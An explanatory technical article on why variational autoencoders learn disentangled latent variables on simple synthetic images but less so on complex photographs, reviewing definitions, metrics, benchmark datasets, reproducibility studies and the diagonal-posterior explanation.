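# Why variational autoencoders disentangle simple images but not complex images and text without supervision

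## What is a variational autoencoder, and what counts as disentanglement?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks trained together on data, such as images. One network, the encoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers. The other, the decoder, turns a list of numbers back into an image. The numbers are called latent variables because they do not appear in the data. Training alone determines what each one represents.

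A variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on simple images without labels often learns latent variables that a person can interpret. Increasing one moves an object to the right, increasing another makes the object bigger, and neither has any other effect. This is called disentanglement. A VAE's training objective includes no term for position or size, so an explanation is needed for why disentanglement occurs on simple images, and why the same training on text or photographs of varied scenes usually produces latent variables that each change several properties at once. That explanation has to start from what the objective does contain and from the definition of disentanglement, which researchers have not settled.

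### The model

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the VAE as a way to fit a latent variable model, which treats data as the outcome of two random steps. The first step draws a vector z from a fixed distribution p(z), called the prior. The second draws an observation x from a distribution p(x|z) that depends on z. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, so the latent variables (the components of z) are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Because the prior has nothing to learn, what the model learns about images goes into p(x|z), which the decoder computes. For black-and-white images, the decoder outputs the probability that each pixel is white. For real-valued data, it outputs the mean of a Gaussian.

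Fitting the model means adjusting the decoder until the training images become probable. The probability of one image, p(x), is an average of p(x|z) over every possible z, and nobody can compute that average exactly when the decoder is a neural network. For the same reason, nobody can compute the exact posterior, p(z|x), which describes which values of z could have produced a given image. Kingma and Welling approximated the posterior with the encoder, whose output q(z|x) is a Gaussian with a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each latent variable j. This is a diagonal posterior, meaning that the latent variables are uncorrelated for any single image. Researchers use it mainly because it takes little computation, though Allen (2024) argues in *Unpicking Data at the Seams* that it is the cause of disentanglement in VAEs.

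In each training step, the encoder maps an image x to means μ and standard deviations σ. The program draws noise ε from a standard Gaussian and computes z = μ + σε, which is a sample from q(z|x). The decoder maps z to a distribution over images, the objective compares that distribution with the original image, and both networks are adjusted slightly to improve the objective. Because the randomness comes only from ε, which doesn't depend on either network, z is a differentiable function of μ and σ, so the gradient can pass through z to the encoder.

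### The training objective

The objective rests on an identity that holds for any encoder:

log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The other quantity on the right therefore can never exceed log p(x), which explains its name, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Raising the ELBO makes the images more probable, or brings the encoder closer to the true posterior, or both. With a weight β on its second term, it reads:

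ELBO(x) = E[ log p(x|z) ] − β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ), with z drawn from q(z|x)

The term E[ log p(x|z) ] rewards accurate reconstruction. It is high when the decoder assigns high probability to an image given a z sampled from the encoder's distribution for that image. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, it amounts to the negative squared error between the image and its reconstruction.

The KL term penalises the encoder's distribution for departing from the prior. For Gaussians it has an exact formula, ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²). A latent variable with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to it. If the encoder gives a latent variable μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.1 for some image, the penalty is about 2.9 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Encoding a latent variable more precisely therefore raises the objective only where it improves reconstruction by more than it increases the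 KL term.

With β = 1, the formula is the standard VAE. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) proposed setting β above 1, which often improves disentanglement but makes images blurrier.

Posterior collapse is a failure in which the encoder returns the prior, μ = 0 and σ = 1, for every image. The KL term for the affected latent variables is then zero, and they carry no information about the image. Collapse can affect all the latent variables or only some, and a few collapsed variables do no harm when the model has more than it needs to represent the data.

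Averaging q(z|x) over all images gives the aggregate posterior, q(z). The total correlation is the KL divergence between q(z) and the product of its one-variable distributions, and it is zero exactly when the latent variables are statistically independent across the dataset. A diagonal posterior does not guarantee this, because two latent variables can be uncorrelated for each image and still rise and fall together from one image to the next. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) showed that the total correlation is one component of the KL term, and proposed that penalising it accounts for the success of the β-VAE. Low total correlation is not enough for disentanglement, since, as *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) pointed out, a fully collapsed encoder has a total correlation of zero but encodes nothing about the images.

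### What "disentangled" means

A factor of variation is a property that varies across the data and helped to generate them, such as position, size or colour. In the most common definition, a representation is disentangled when each latent variable responds to only one factor. Kim and Mnih take this definition from a 2013 review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent.

Suppose a set of 64-by-64-pixel images shows a white square on a black background, and only the square's horizontal position and width vary. One decoder places the square 32 + 10z₁ pixels from the left edge and makes it 12 + 3z₂ pixels wide. Raising z₁ by one unit moves the square 10 pixels to the right without changing its width, and raising z₂ by one unit widens it by 3 pixels without changing its position, so this decoder is disentangled. A second decoder uses (z₁ + z₂)/√2 in place of z₁ and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 in place of z₂. Raising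 z₁ by one unit then moves the square about 7 pixels to the right and widens it by about 2, while raising z₂ by one unit moves it about 7 pixels to the right and narrows it by about 2. The code still contains both position and width, and anyone who knew the formula could recover them, but neither corresponds to a single latent variable.

The two decoders generate the same images with the same probabilities, because a standard Gaussian remains a standard Gaussian after a rotation. Any preference for the disentangled decoder must therefore come from an inductive bias, which is anything in the model, the training method or the data that makes some solutions more likely than others that fit equally well. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for arbitrary data, unsupervised disentanglement is impossible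 without inductive biases in both the model and the data.

Position and width are obvious factors for the square, but disentanglement is harder to define than this example suggests. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, found little agreement in the field about what counts as a factor, whether one factor may occupy several latent variables, or whether the latent axes should be unique.

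A model's representation does not by itself determine which quantities should count as factors. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit with a resistor. Sensors can measure temperature, resistance, current and voltage separately, but resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. A model that recovers just temperature and current has therefore lost no information, though a model with a latent variable for voltage has also found something real.

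Researchers agree that each latent variable should encode at most one factor, a property called modularity. They disagree about whether each factor should also be encoded in a single latent variable, which is called compactness. A representation can be modular without being compact if two latent variables both encode only position, and compact without being modular if one latent variable encodes both position and colour. Someone might not require compactness because of factors like hue. Hues form a circle, so a single number for hue must jump somewhere, while a pair of numbers can change smoothly all the way round.

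Higgins and colleagues proposed defining disentanglement in terms of transformations instead of "factors". Their example is a small grid world with one object that can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour. Each kind of change leaves the other two properties alone. They call a representation disentangled if it splits into independent parts, of any dimension, such that each kind of change affects only one part. Counterintuitively, rotations of an object in three dimensions cannot be disentangled into rotations about three axes, because the result depends on the order of the rotations. Whether a representation is disentangled also depends on which kinds of change are chosen. A code with one two-dimensional part for position and another part for colour is disentangled if the chosen kinds are "position" and "colour", but entangled if they are "horizontal", "vertical" and "colour".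 Higgins and colleagues take a suitable choice as given and do not explain how to find it.

Allen instead defines disentanglement in terms of probability. A model is disentangled if the density of the images it generates factorises into independent one-dimensional pieces, each belonging to one latent variable. This definition has the advantage of not relying on human concepts, but it therefore guarantees a recognisable meaning such as "hair colour" only if the independent pieces of the data happen to correspond to one.

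Most VAE methods, and most of the scores used to evaluate them, assume the strict definition of disentanglement, with one latent variable per factor. Kim and Mnih also use this definition but call it simplistic, because it doesn't allow for factors that are correlated or arranged in a hierarchy. They consider it better suited to synthetic data than to most realistic data. Nobody can list the factors in a street scene the way they can for a computer-drawn square, so some of the apparent failure on complex images may be due to the definition as much as to the VAE.

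### How researchers judge it

The oldest way to assess disentanglement is to inspect latent traversals. A latent traversal is a row of generated images in which one latent variable takes a series of values while the rest stay fixed. If the only change along the row is a square moving sideways, that latent variable is judged to be disentangled. This method does not need a record of the true factors, and Kim and Mnih regard it as the only viable option when no such record exists. However, they consider it a poor way to compare algorithms. For a fair comparison, a person would have to judge traversals from many starting images, many training runs and several points during training, and those judgements are subjective. A traversal chosen for a paper also gives little idea of how often training produces a model that good.

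When the factors are known, researchers can score disentanglement. Chen and colleagues introduced one such score, the mutual information gap (MIG). To compute it, researchers measure the mutual information between each latent variable and each factor, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For each factor, they subtract the second-highest value from the highest and divide the difference by the factor's entropy, which is the total uncertainty about that factor. The MIG is the average of these results over all factors and lies between 0 and 1.

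Suppose horizontal position takes 32 equally likely values, so its entropy is 5 bits. The numbers below are invented and describe three encoders, each with three latent variables.

| Encoder | z₁ and position | z₂ and position | z₃ and position | Gap for position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent variable for position | 4.0 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.1 bits | (4.0 − 0.5) / 5 = 0.70 |
| Position and size mixed | 2.1 bits | 1.9 bits | 0.1 bits | (2.1 − 1.9) / 5 = 0.04 |
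| Position stored twice | 4.0 bits | 3.9 bits | 0.1 bits | (4.0 − 3.9) / 5 = 0.02 |

The mixed encoder correctly scores close to zero. The encoder that stores position twice also scores close to zero, even if neither copy responds to anything else. Chen and colleagues intended this because they see no need for a second latent variable when one already models a factor reliably. Someone who requires only modularity would consider the second encoder's low score a mistake.

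Three other scores appear often:

- DCI (disentanglement, completeness, informativeness) uses predictors that estimate each factor from the whole code, and its disentanglement part measures how far each latent variable matters for predicting only one factor.
- SAP (separated attribute predictability) measures, for each factor, the gap in predictive accuracy between the best single latent variable and the runner-up.
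- The FactorVAE score comes from batches of images that share the value of one factor, and measures how reliably the latent variable that varies least within a batch identifies the shared factor.

Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score to fix a flaw in an earlier score from the β-VAE paper, in which a linear classifier predicts which factor the images share. One β-VAE they trained scored 100 per cent on that test, excluding object shape, even though it did not encode orientation at all. The classifier could infer that orientation was the shared factor whenever no other factor appeared to be fixed.

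The newer scores also have faults. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement (2019)* describes a representation that meets its definition of disentanglement but gets a DCI of only 0.6. DCI uses entropy, so when a latent variable reflects one factor well and all the others equally poorly, the many weak dependencies still lower the score. Joshi and colleagues built artificial encoders whose degree of entanglement they knew in advance, and every score they studied closely failed in at least one common setting. For an entangled encoder, for instance, DCI rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 as the number of latent variables per factor grew from 1.5 to 10. These failures matter less for the VAE literature because the standard benchmark models have ten latent variables for about five factors, and at that ratio the scores in Joshi and colleagues' tests still distinguished entangled encoders from disentangled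 ones.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models and found that most of the scores they compared rose and fell together, strongly on simple two-dimensional shapes but only mildly on most other data. The choice of score could still change which of two models ranked higher. Two models trained on the same images had traversals that looked about equally good, yet one had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI of 0.77, and the other had a MIG of 0.33 and a DCI of 0.94. A small difference in a single score is therefore weak evidence that one model disentangles better than another, and a large difference across several scores is stronger evidence.

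### The datasets

The same few image collections return in nearly every experiment. "Synthetic" in the table means that a computer program drew the images.

| Dataset | What the images show | Synthetic? | Are the true factors known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | No, scans | Only which digit it is; not slant or stroke thickness |
| dSprites | A white square, ellipse or heart on black | Yes | Yes: shape, scale, orientation, horizontal and vertical position |
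| Color-, Noisy- and Scream-dSprites | The dSprites shapes with random colour, noise or a painted background | Yes, though the Scream backgrounds come from a real painting | Yes for the shapes; the added colour, noise and background do not count as factors |
| Shapes3D | A solid object in a simple coloured room | Yes | Yes: shape, scale, orientation, and colours of floor, wall and object |
| Cars3D | Car models from different viewpoints | Yes | Yes: car model and two viewing angles |
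| SmallNORB | Toy figures under different lighting | No, photographs | Yes: category, two viewing angles and lighting |
| MPI3D | A robot arm holding an object | No in the version with real photographs; simulated versions also exist | Yes: object colour, shape and size, camera height, background colour and two arm positions |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | No, photographs | No; there are labels for attributes such as smiling or glasses, but no full list of factors |

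dSprites contains every combination of its factor values exactly once: 3 shapes, 6 scales, 40 orientations and 32 positions in each direction make 737,280 images. Shapes3D does the same with 480,000. A large heart is consequently as common as a small one, and no position favours any shape. Joshi and colleagues note that independent sampling of this kind is standard in disentanglement benchmarks. Photographs from everyday life rarely have the property. In a collection of portraits, for example, beards and long hair do not occur independently of each other.

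Locatello and colleagues made the three dSprites variants to add variation that the listed factors do not explain. Color-dSprites gives each colour channel of the shape a random brightness. Noisy-dSprites replaces the black background with random noise. Scream-dSprites uses a random patch of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* with shifted colours as the background, and the shape appears as a region of inverted colour. The variants make the pixels harder to model but keep the factors the same, so different factors cannot explain a drop in a score.

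SmallNORB and MPI3D contain photographs with known factors, but the researchers staged the scenes and varied a handful of settings one at a time, so the variation is as orderly as in dSprites. CelebA, with 202,599 face images, is the only collection in the table with uncontrolled photographs of varied subjects. Kim and Mnih could report disentanglement scores for dSprites and Shapes3D, but only reconstruction error and traversals for CelebA.

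## How strong is the evidence that VAEs succeed on simple images and fail on complex ones?

The evidence only partly supports the claim that VAEs succeed on simple images and fail on complex ones. VAEs can disentangle simple images without labels, but only some training runs succeed, and even those tend to miss a factor. Disentanglement scores are lower on several harder datasets, but they do not fall steadily as images become more complex, and most of them cannot be computed for everyday photographs.

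The evidence is hard to judge partly because "complex" covers several differences. Compared with dSprites, a street photograph has more factors of variation, the factors depend on one another, surfaces have texture, the camera adds noise, and no record of the true factors exists. Each difference may affect disentanglement differently, and a few experiments come close to changing one at a time.

### Early results on MNIST and dSprites

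On MNIST, the usual evidence is a latent traversal. Changing one latent variable makes a handwritten digit lean further to the right, changing another thickens its strokes, and the digit otherwise looks much the same. The dataset has no labels for slant, so a researcher cannot compute a MIG for it without first measuring the slant of every image. Without that measurement, nobody knows whether the "slant" variable also carries some information about thickness, or whether a second latent variable also encodes slant. MNIST traversals show that a VAE can find slant and thickness, but not how cleanly it separates them, because a person looking at a row of digits notices large side effects and misses small ones.

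dSprites made a numerical test possible. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, trained a VAE with ten latent variables and β = 4 on its images. Five latent variables came to carry information: one for horizontal position, one for vertical position, one for scale and two for rotation. The other five returned to the prior. The two rotation variables behaved roughly like the sine and cosine of the angle. Higgins and colleagues called the result "good (while not perfect)", and they left shape out of their list of factors because they were studying only continuous ones.

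They also scored disentanglement by changing one factor between two images and training a linear classifier to identify that factor from the change in the latent variables. The classifier did about as well with the β = 4 model's latent variables as with the true factor values, and clearly better than with those of the β = 1 or β = 0 model.

This success depended on how finely the images covered each factor. The disentanglement score fell when Higgins and colleagues removed intermediate values, so that neighbouring images of an object differed in more pixels. Having fewer images doesn't fully explain the drop, because the same VAE still disentangled a subset of about 55 per cent of the data that kept the small steps. Few collections of photographs show the same object moving in such small steps.

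### Repeating the dSprites result

The 2017 β-VAE paper reported a score of 99.23 per cent on dSprites for β = 4, using a similar classifier test. Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues tried to reproduce this result in *β-VAE Reproducibility* (2021). They also ran the test with shape as a fifth factor and compared the VAEs with principal component analysis (PCA), a much older method that finds only linear patterns. The table gives mean scores.

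| Model | β-VAE paper, four factors | Repeat, four factors | Repeat, five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, β = 4 | 99.23% | 89.09% | 74.53% |
| VAE, β = 1 | 61.58% | 82.39% | 64.31% |
| PCA | 84.9% | 88.95% | 69.79% |

The advantage of β = 4 over β = 1 shrank from about 38 percentage points to about 7. With four factors, the β = 4 scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 16 points. Their median was 95.15 per cent, so a few bad runs pulled the mean down. Fil and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may have arisen because the original paper discarded the worst half of its training runs.

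The original figure was achievable with a convolutional network, which is better suited to images. Scores often came close to 100 per cent for four factors and reached about 90 per cent for five. But when Fil and colleagues inspected traversals from models with nearly perfect scores, they generally found that only two of the five factors were well learned, and even those were sometimes entangled. Together with PCA's high score, this suggests that the classifier test is so easy to pass that a high score doesn't establish disentanglement.

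The MIG is a stricter metric. The best β-VAE that Chen and colleagues trained on dSprites scored 0.50. Average scores are much lower; *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) reports 0.24 for a β-VAE with β = 4.

Orientation accounts for part of the shortfall. In *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026), a β-VAE with β = 10 recovered orientation less well than any other factor in dSprites, the standard simple dataset. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, an ellipse after a half turn and a heart only after a full turn, so no single latent variable can smoothly encode the visible orientation of all three.

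### The large study of 2019

A single successful model cannot show how often training succeeds. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* by training 12,600 models, all with the same convolutional architecture and ten latent variables. They compared six methods: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE. All six add something to the standard VAE objective, such as a heavier KL term or a penalty on total correlation. They trained each method on seven datasets, at six regularisation strengths (β or its equivalent) and with 50 random seeds, which fix the initial weights and the other random choices in training.

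The methods' scores overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently best. On average across datasets and scores, the choice of objective explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement. Objective and regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent, and Locatello and colleagues attribute the remaining 41 per cent to the random seed. Runs varied so much that a poor setting could often score higher than a good one.

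The averages conceal large differences between datasets. The next table gives the figures for the MIG alone.

| Dataset | Variance explained by objective | By objective and strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 26% | 72% | 28% |
| Color-dSprites | 26% | 76% | 24% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 11% | 29% | 71% |
| Scream-dSprites | 45% | 66% | 34% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 59% | 41% |
| Cars3D | 34% | 59% | 41% |
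| SmallNORB | 71% | 88% | 12% |

Adding background noise to dSprites raised the share of variation in results due to the random seed from 28 to 71 per cent, so researchers have much less control over the outcome on noisy images. But a small share doesn't mean the model succeeded, because results can be consistently poor across seeds.

This dependence on luck would matter less if researchers could recognise a good run without knowing the true factors. Locatello and colleagues tried two ways to do this. The first used quantities available during training: reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO and the total correlation. None was a reliable guide, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a later summary, describes them as "rather uncorrelated with disentanglement".

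The second way was to find the best settings on a dataset with known factors and reuse them elsewhere. On a different dataset, judged by the same score, the transferred settings matched or beat a randomly chosen model 59.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for random choice. On the same dataset with a new seed, the figure was 80.7 per cent. Good settings carried over consistently only between dSprites and Color-dSprites. The extended study by Locatello and colleagues, which added photographs from MPI3D, gave almost the same figure for transfer to a different dataset, 59.6 per cent.

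Some of the apparent gap between simple and complex images could therefore come from selection. A researcher can train 50 models on dSprites, score them all and publish the best. If the 50 models were trained on portraits, the best might be much better than the average, but nobody would know which one it was.

*Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (Estermann, Marks and Yanik, 2020) tested a rule for selecting models without labels. The rule favours models that resemble others trained with the same settings, on the theory that disentangled models are all essentially alike, while entangled ones can differ in many ways. On dSprites, the rule selected consistent models, but they disentangled only the factors that change the most pixels. One model scored 0.899 for agreement with others trained with the same settings, but only 0.198 on the MIG.

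Estermann and colleagues then extended this partial success into a longer procedure. They restricted the dataset to images in which the learned factors barely varied, trained again to find the remaining factors, and repeated the process. They then used the values of all the latent variables they had found as labels to train a final model. On dSprites and Shapes3D, its scores came close to those of models trained with the true labels. VAEs can therefore disentangle simple images consistently without human labels, but not through ordinary training.

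The 2019 study provides less evidence about complex images than its size might suggest. It acknowledges that it used mostly synthetic images with a few independent factors whose values were evenly distributed. Its impossibility theorem does not fill this gap, because the theorem applies equally to simple and complex images.

### Noise and texture

Comparing the dSprites variants separates the effect of noise from that of texture. In *Learning disentangled representations with the Wasserstein Autoencoder*, Gaujac, Feige and Barber (2020) published average scores for β-TCVAE and FactorVAE, two VAE methods that penalise total correlation, on plain, noisy and Scream-textured dSprites, and on SmallNORB. For each dataset, they tried six regularisation strengths and reported the scores for one.

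| Dataset | MIG, β-TCVAE | MIG, FactorVAE | FactorVAE score, β-TCVAE | FactorVAE score, FactorVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.235 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Noisy-dSprites | 0.101 | 0.066 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Scream-dSprites | 0.261 | 0.256 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| SmallNORB | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Noise cut the MIG by more than half for both methods. With texture (Scream-dSprites), the MIG rose slightly, while the FactorVAE score fell by about 0.1. The standard deviations for the MIG on Scream-dSprites were around 0.1, so the rise is too small to be meaningful, but a drop as large as the one from noise would probably have been visible.

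Reconstruction quality does not explain this pattern. Locatello and colleagues found that models trained on Noisy-dSprites reproduced the shape reasonably well and left out the noise, while models trained on Scream-dSprites lost the shape. Yet disentanglement scores were lower on Noisy-dSprites. A VAE can evidently reconstruct an object well without giving each of its properties a separate latent variable.

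MIG scores on SmallNORB are close to zero. Its images are photographs, but that may not be why the scores are low. The dataset has 50 toys in only five categories, so toys in the same category differ in form, and the listed factors don't include those differences.

### More factors and richer scenes

Visual richness alone does not seem to cause failure, because β-VAEs score higher on Shapes3D than on dSprites, even though Shapes3D has coloured rooms and one more factor. *Variantional autoencoder with decremental information bottleneck for disentanglement* (2023) reports a MIG of 0.17 on dSprites and 0.42 on Shapes3D for a β-VAE with β = 6. *Disentanglement in Difference* reports 0.24 and 0.47 with β = 4.

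In the 2023 paper, DCI also rises, from 0.30 on dSprites to 0.68 on Shapes3D, but in *Disentanglement in Difference* it falls from 0.42 to 0.32. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), the β-VAE has the highest MIG of the models tested on Shapes3D, at only 0.169. Scores for the same type of model on the same dataset thus vary widely between papers. Comparisons between datasets are safest within a single paper, and even there the result can depend on which score is used.

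No experiment described here changes only the number of factors. Cars3D has three factors and MPI3D has seven, but their images also differ in almost every other way. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three VAE methods reach FactorVAE scores between about 0.86 and 0.94 on Cars3D. On the simplest rendered version of MPI3D, the best VAE method reaches 0.41. This is one of the clearest drops in the recent literature, and neither set of images includes photographs.

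Chi and colleagues' own method scored 0.931 on those MPI3D images, and its DCI was 0.710, against 0.300 for the best VAE. The method uses flow matching, in which a network learns to move random noise towards the data along continuous paths, and it starts from a pretrained image encoder. It also differs from a VAE in several other ways, so we cannot tell from this result what the VAEs lacked. The result does show that the images contain enough structure for a method to separate most of the factors without labels for them, so the complexity of the data cannot be the whole explanation.

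Raising β, the standard remedy on dSprites, did not help on the same rendered images. Fil and colleagues got their best scores with β = 0.1, followed by β = 1. They suggest that the reconstruction term is larger relative to the KL term on harder images, so the same β produces a different balance between the two. They conclude that β above 1 is no longer best for very complex data, but their evidence is this one dataset, which is complex only compared with other benchmarks.

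### Rendered images and real photographs

Researchers can also use MPI3D to separate the effect of photography from the effect of the scene, because it has three versions with the same factors. In *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues (2019) took 1,036,800 photographs of the robot arm and its objects, one for each combination of the seven factors. They then rendered the same scenes twice, once in a simple style and once so realistically that the renderings are hard to tell from the photographs.

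Gondal and colleagues trained 270 models, using six methods, five settings and three seeds on each version of the dataset. Reconstructions were worst for the real photographs. The MIG varied so much from run to run that the researchers thought it was difficult to draw firm conclusions. But models trained on renderings clearly did badly on photographs.

Settings transferred better than trained models. The settings that worked best on the realistic renderings beat a random choice on the photographs 72 per cent of the time, and the best settings from the simple renderings did so 78 per cent of the time. Both rates are well above the 59.3 per cent that Locatello and colleagues found between unrelated datasets, perhaps because the renderings and photographs share the same scenes and factors.

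*Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) reports that a VAE with a total correlation penalty had mediocre FactorVAE scores both when trained and tested on realistic renderings (0.5800) and when trained and tested on photographs (0.5793). Training on renderings and testing on photographs gave 0.3614, and the reverse gave 0.3443. These are single figures without a measure of spread, but they don't suggest that real photographs are harder to disentangle than good renderings of the same scene.

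Work from 2025 has not changed the evidence much, and scored tests on photographs still mostly use staged scenes. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) reports a DCI of only 0.031 for a β-VAE on MPI3D. That test used combinations of factor values absent from the training images, which makes it harder than the usual one. *L-VAE* (2025) uses the MPI3D version with real-world objects, but its other three datasets are computer-generated.

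### Dependent factors and photographs without known factors

Factors in everyday photographs also depend on one another, which makes success hard even to define, as an early experiment by Higgins and colleagues shows. Their images showed an "amoeba" with four arms. Two hidden factors each set the lengths of one pair of arms, so the arms in a pair never varied independently. After training, each hidden factor had its own latent variable, a third latent variable switched between two halves of one factor's range, and none represented a single arm.

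Higgins and colleagues counted this as a success, because the VAE had found the two quantities that varied. Someone who had listed four arm lengths as the factors would have called the same model entangled. A VAE trained on portraits might likewise use one latent variable for beards and short hair if the two usually occur together.

Researchers can at least check whether repeated training on such photographs gives the same latent variables. Galperin and Köthe (2026) did this in *From Core to Detail* with the portraits in CelebA. Tuned variants of the β-VAE reproduced at most 16 features across seeds. β-VAEs in these experiments learned no more than about 20 meaningful features, however many latent variables they had. The researchers' own model, an invertible network with an added penalty that favours particular latent axes, reproduced up to 150 features. An invertible network without that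 penalty reproduced none.

By this measure, the axes that β-VAEs learn from photographs of faces are far from arbitrary, but they capture only a small part of the repeatable structure that another unsupervised method can find. Repeatability is also a weaker property than disentanglement. A latent variable that changes hair colour and lighting together is entangled even if every training run produces it.

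## What in a VAE favours particular latent axes?

β-VAEs trained repeatedly on the CelebA portraits learned some of the same features each time, so something in a VAE must favour particular latent axes. It is not the prior, which looks the same after any rotation. The best-supported explanation is the diagonal posterior.

Rotating every code that a VAE's encoder produces, then reversing the rotation before decoding, leaves the reconstructions unchanged. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) proves that the log-likelihood and the ELBO also stay the same, as long as the encoder's distributions can rotate along with their means. The paper concludes that likelihood-based methods with a symmetric prior "cannot claim to be designed to produce disentangled representations".

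The encoder of a standard VAE outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each latent variable but no correlations, so it cannot freely rotate its distributions. With two latent variables, its distribution for an image is an ellipse whose long and short axes run parallel to the latent axes. Rotating the ellipse by 45 degrees would tilt it, unless it were a circle, and the encoder cannot represent a tilted ellipse. Kumar and Poole (2020) state in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* that a diagonal Gaussian, which has no correlations, stays diagonal under every rotation only if all its variances are equal. If they all differ, the only rotations and reflections that keep it diagonal are those that reorder the latent variables or reverse their signs, which doesn't affect disentanglement.

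### The linear case

A linear decoder shows how strong this effect is, because every quantity has an exact formula. The model is probabilistic PCA, a version of principal component analysis with explicit noise:

x = Wz + noise, where z has a standard Gaussian prior and the noise has variance σ² in every direction

For data with mean zero, the matrices W that make the data most probable are

W = U (Λ − σ²I)^½ R

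The columns of U are the principal directions of the data, and the diagonal entries of Λ are the variances along them. R is any rotation or reflection of the latent space. The model's covariance for the data is WWᵀ + σ²I, which does not depend on R because RRᵀ = I. Every R therefore fits the data equally well, however many examples there are.

The posterior does depend on R. Its covariance is Σ = (I + WᵀW/σ²)⁻¹, the same for every data point. Substituting the formula for W gives WᵀW = Rᵀ(Λ − σ²I)R, and writing I as RᵀR turns the sum in the brackets into RᵀΛR/σ². The result is

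Σ = σ² Rᵀ Λ⁻¹ R

An encoder that can output any covariance can match this posterior for every R, but an encoder restricted to diagonal covariances can match it only if RᵀΛ⁻¹R is diagonal. When the variances in Λ all differ, that happens only if R does no more than reorder or flip the axes. Allen credits Lucas and colleagues (2019) with observing that a linear VAE loses the rotational freedom of probabilistic PCA in this way.

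Suppose the data have variances of 4 and 1 along their two principal directions, and σ² = 0.1. If the latent axes align with these directions, the latent variables are uncorrelated in the true posterior, with variances of 0.1/4 = 0.025 and 0.1/1 = 0.1. A diagonal approximate posterior can match this exactly, so aligned axes incur no penalty.

Now rotate the latent axes by 45 degrees. The posterior variance of each latent variable becomes 0.0625, and their correlation has a magnitude of 0.6. The inverse of the covariance matrix has 25 in both diagonal positions and a magnitude of 15 off the diagonal. The diagonal Gaussian that loses least has a variance of 1/25 = 0.04 for each latent variable, and the KL divergence from it to the true posterior is

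½ ln( 25 × 25 / (25² − 15²) ) = ½ ln(1.5625) ≈ 0.22 nats

The rotated model's ELBO falls short of its log-likelihood by about 0.223 nats per data point, or about 2,230 nats for a dataset of 10,000. The rotated model fits the data as well as the unrotated one, but it scores lower on the training objective.

For variances λ₁ and λ₂ and a rotation by an angle θ, the penalty is ½ ln(1 + (λ₁ − λ₂)² sin²(2θ) / (4λ₁λ₂)). The noise variance cancels, so in the linear case the penalty depends only on the angle and the ratio of the two variances.

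| Rotation | Cost in nats, variances 4 and 1 | Variances 1.1 and 1 | Variances 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.032 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 22.5° | 0.124 | 0.0006 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.223 | 0.0011 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A 90-degree rotation doesn't change the objective, because it only swaps the axes and reverses a sign. If the variances are equal, no rotation changes the objective, so the axes are arbitrary. If the variances are nearly equal, the best axes are unique in principle, but rotating them barely worsens the objective.

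Allen trained linear VAEs with either full or diagonal covariances. Both kinds learned the distribution of the data, but only the diagonal-covariance models aligned their latent axes with the data's principal directions. The diagonal-covariance models also took noticeably longer to train, because only a few solutions worked for them, whereas any rotation worked for the full-covariance models.

These axes are the principal directions of the data, which may not be the factors a person would name. If two factors change the data in directions that aren't at right angles, PCA finds a different pair of directions that are. Allen doesn't regard this as an error, because rotating the original factors would have produced exactly the same distribution of data.

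### From linear decoders to neural networks

A neural network decoder is nonlinear, so no single matrix W describes it. Near any one code, though, it is approximately linear, and its Jacobian J takes the place of W. Column j of J is an image showing how each pixel changes when latent variable j increases slightly. The entry of JᵀJ in row i and column j is the dot product of images i and j. It is zero when the two images are orthogonal, meaning that they don't overlap or their overlaps cancel.

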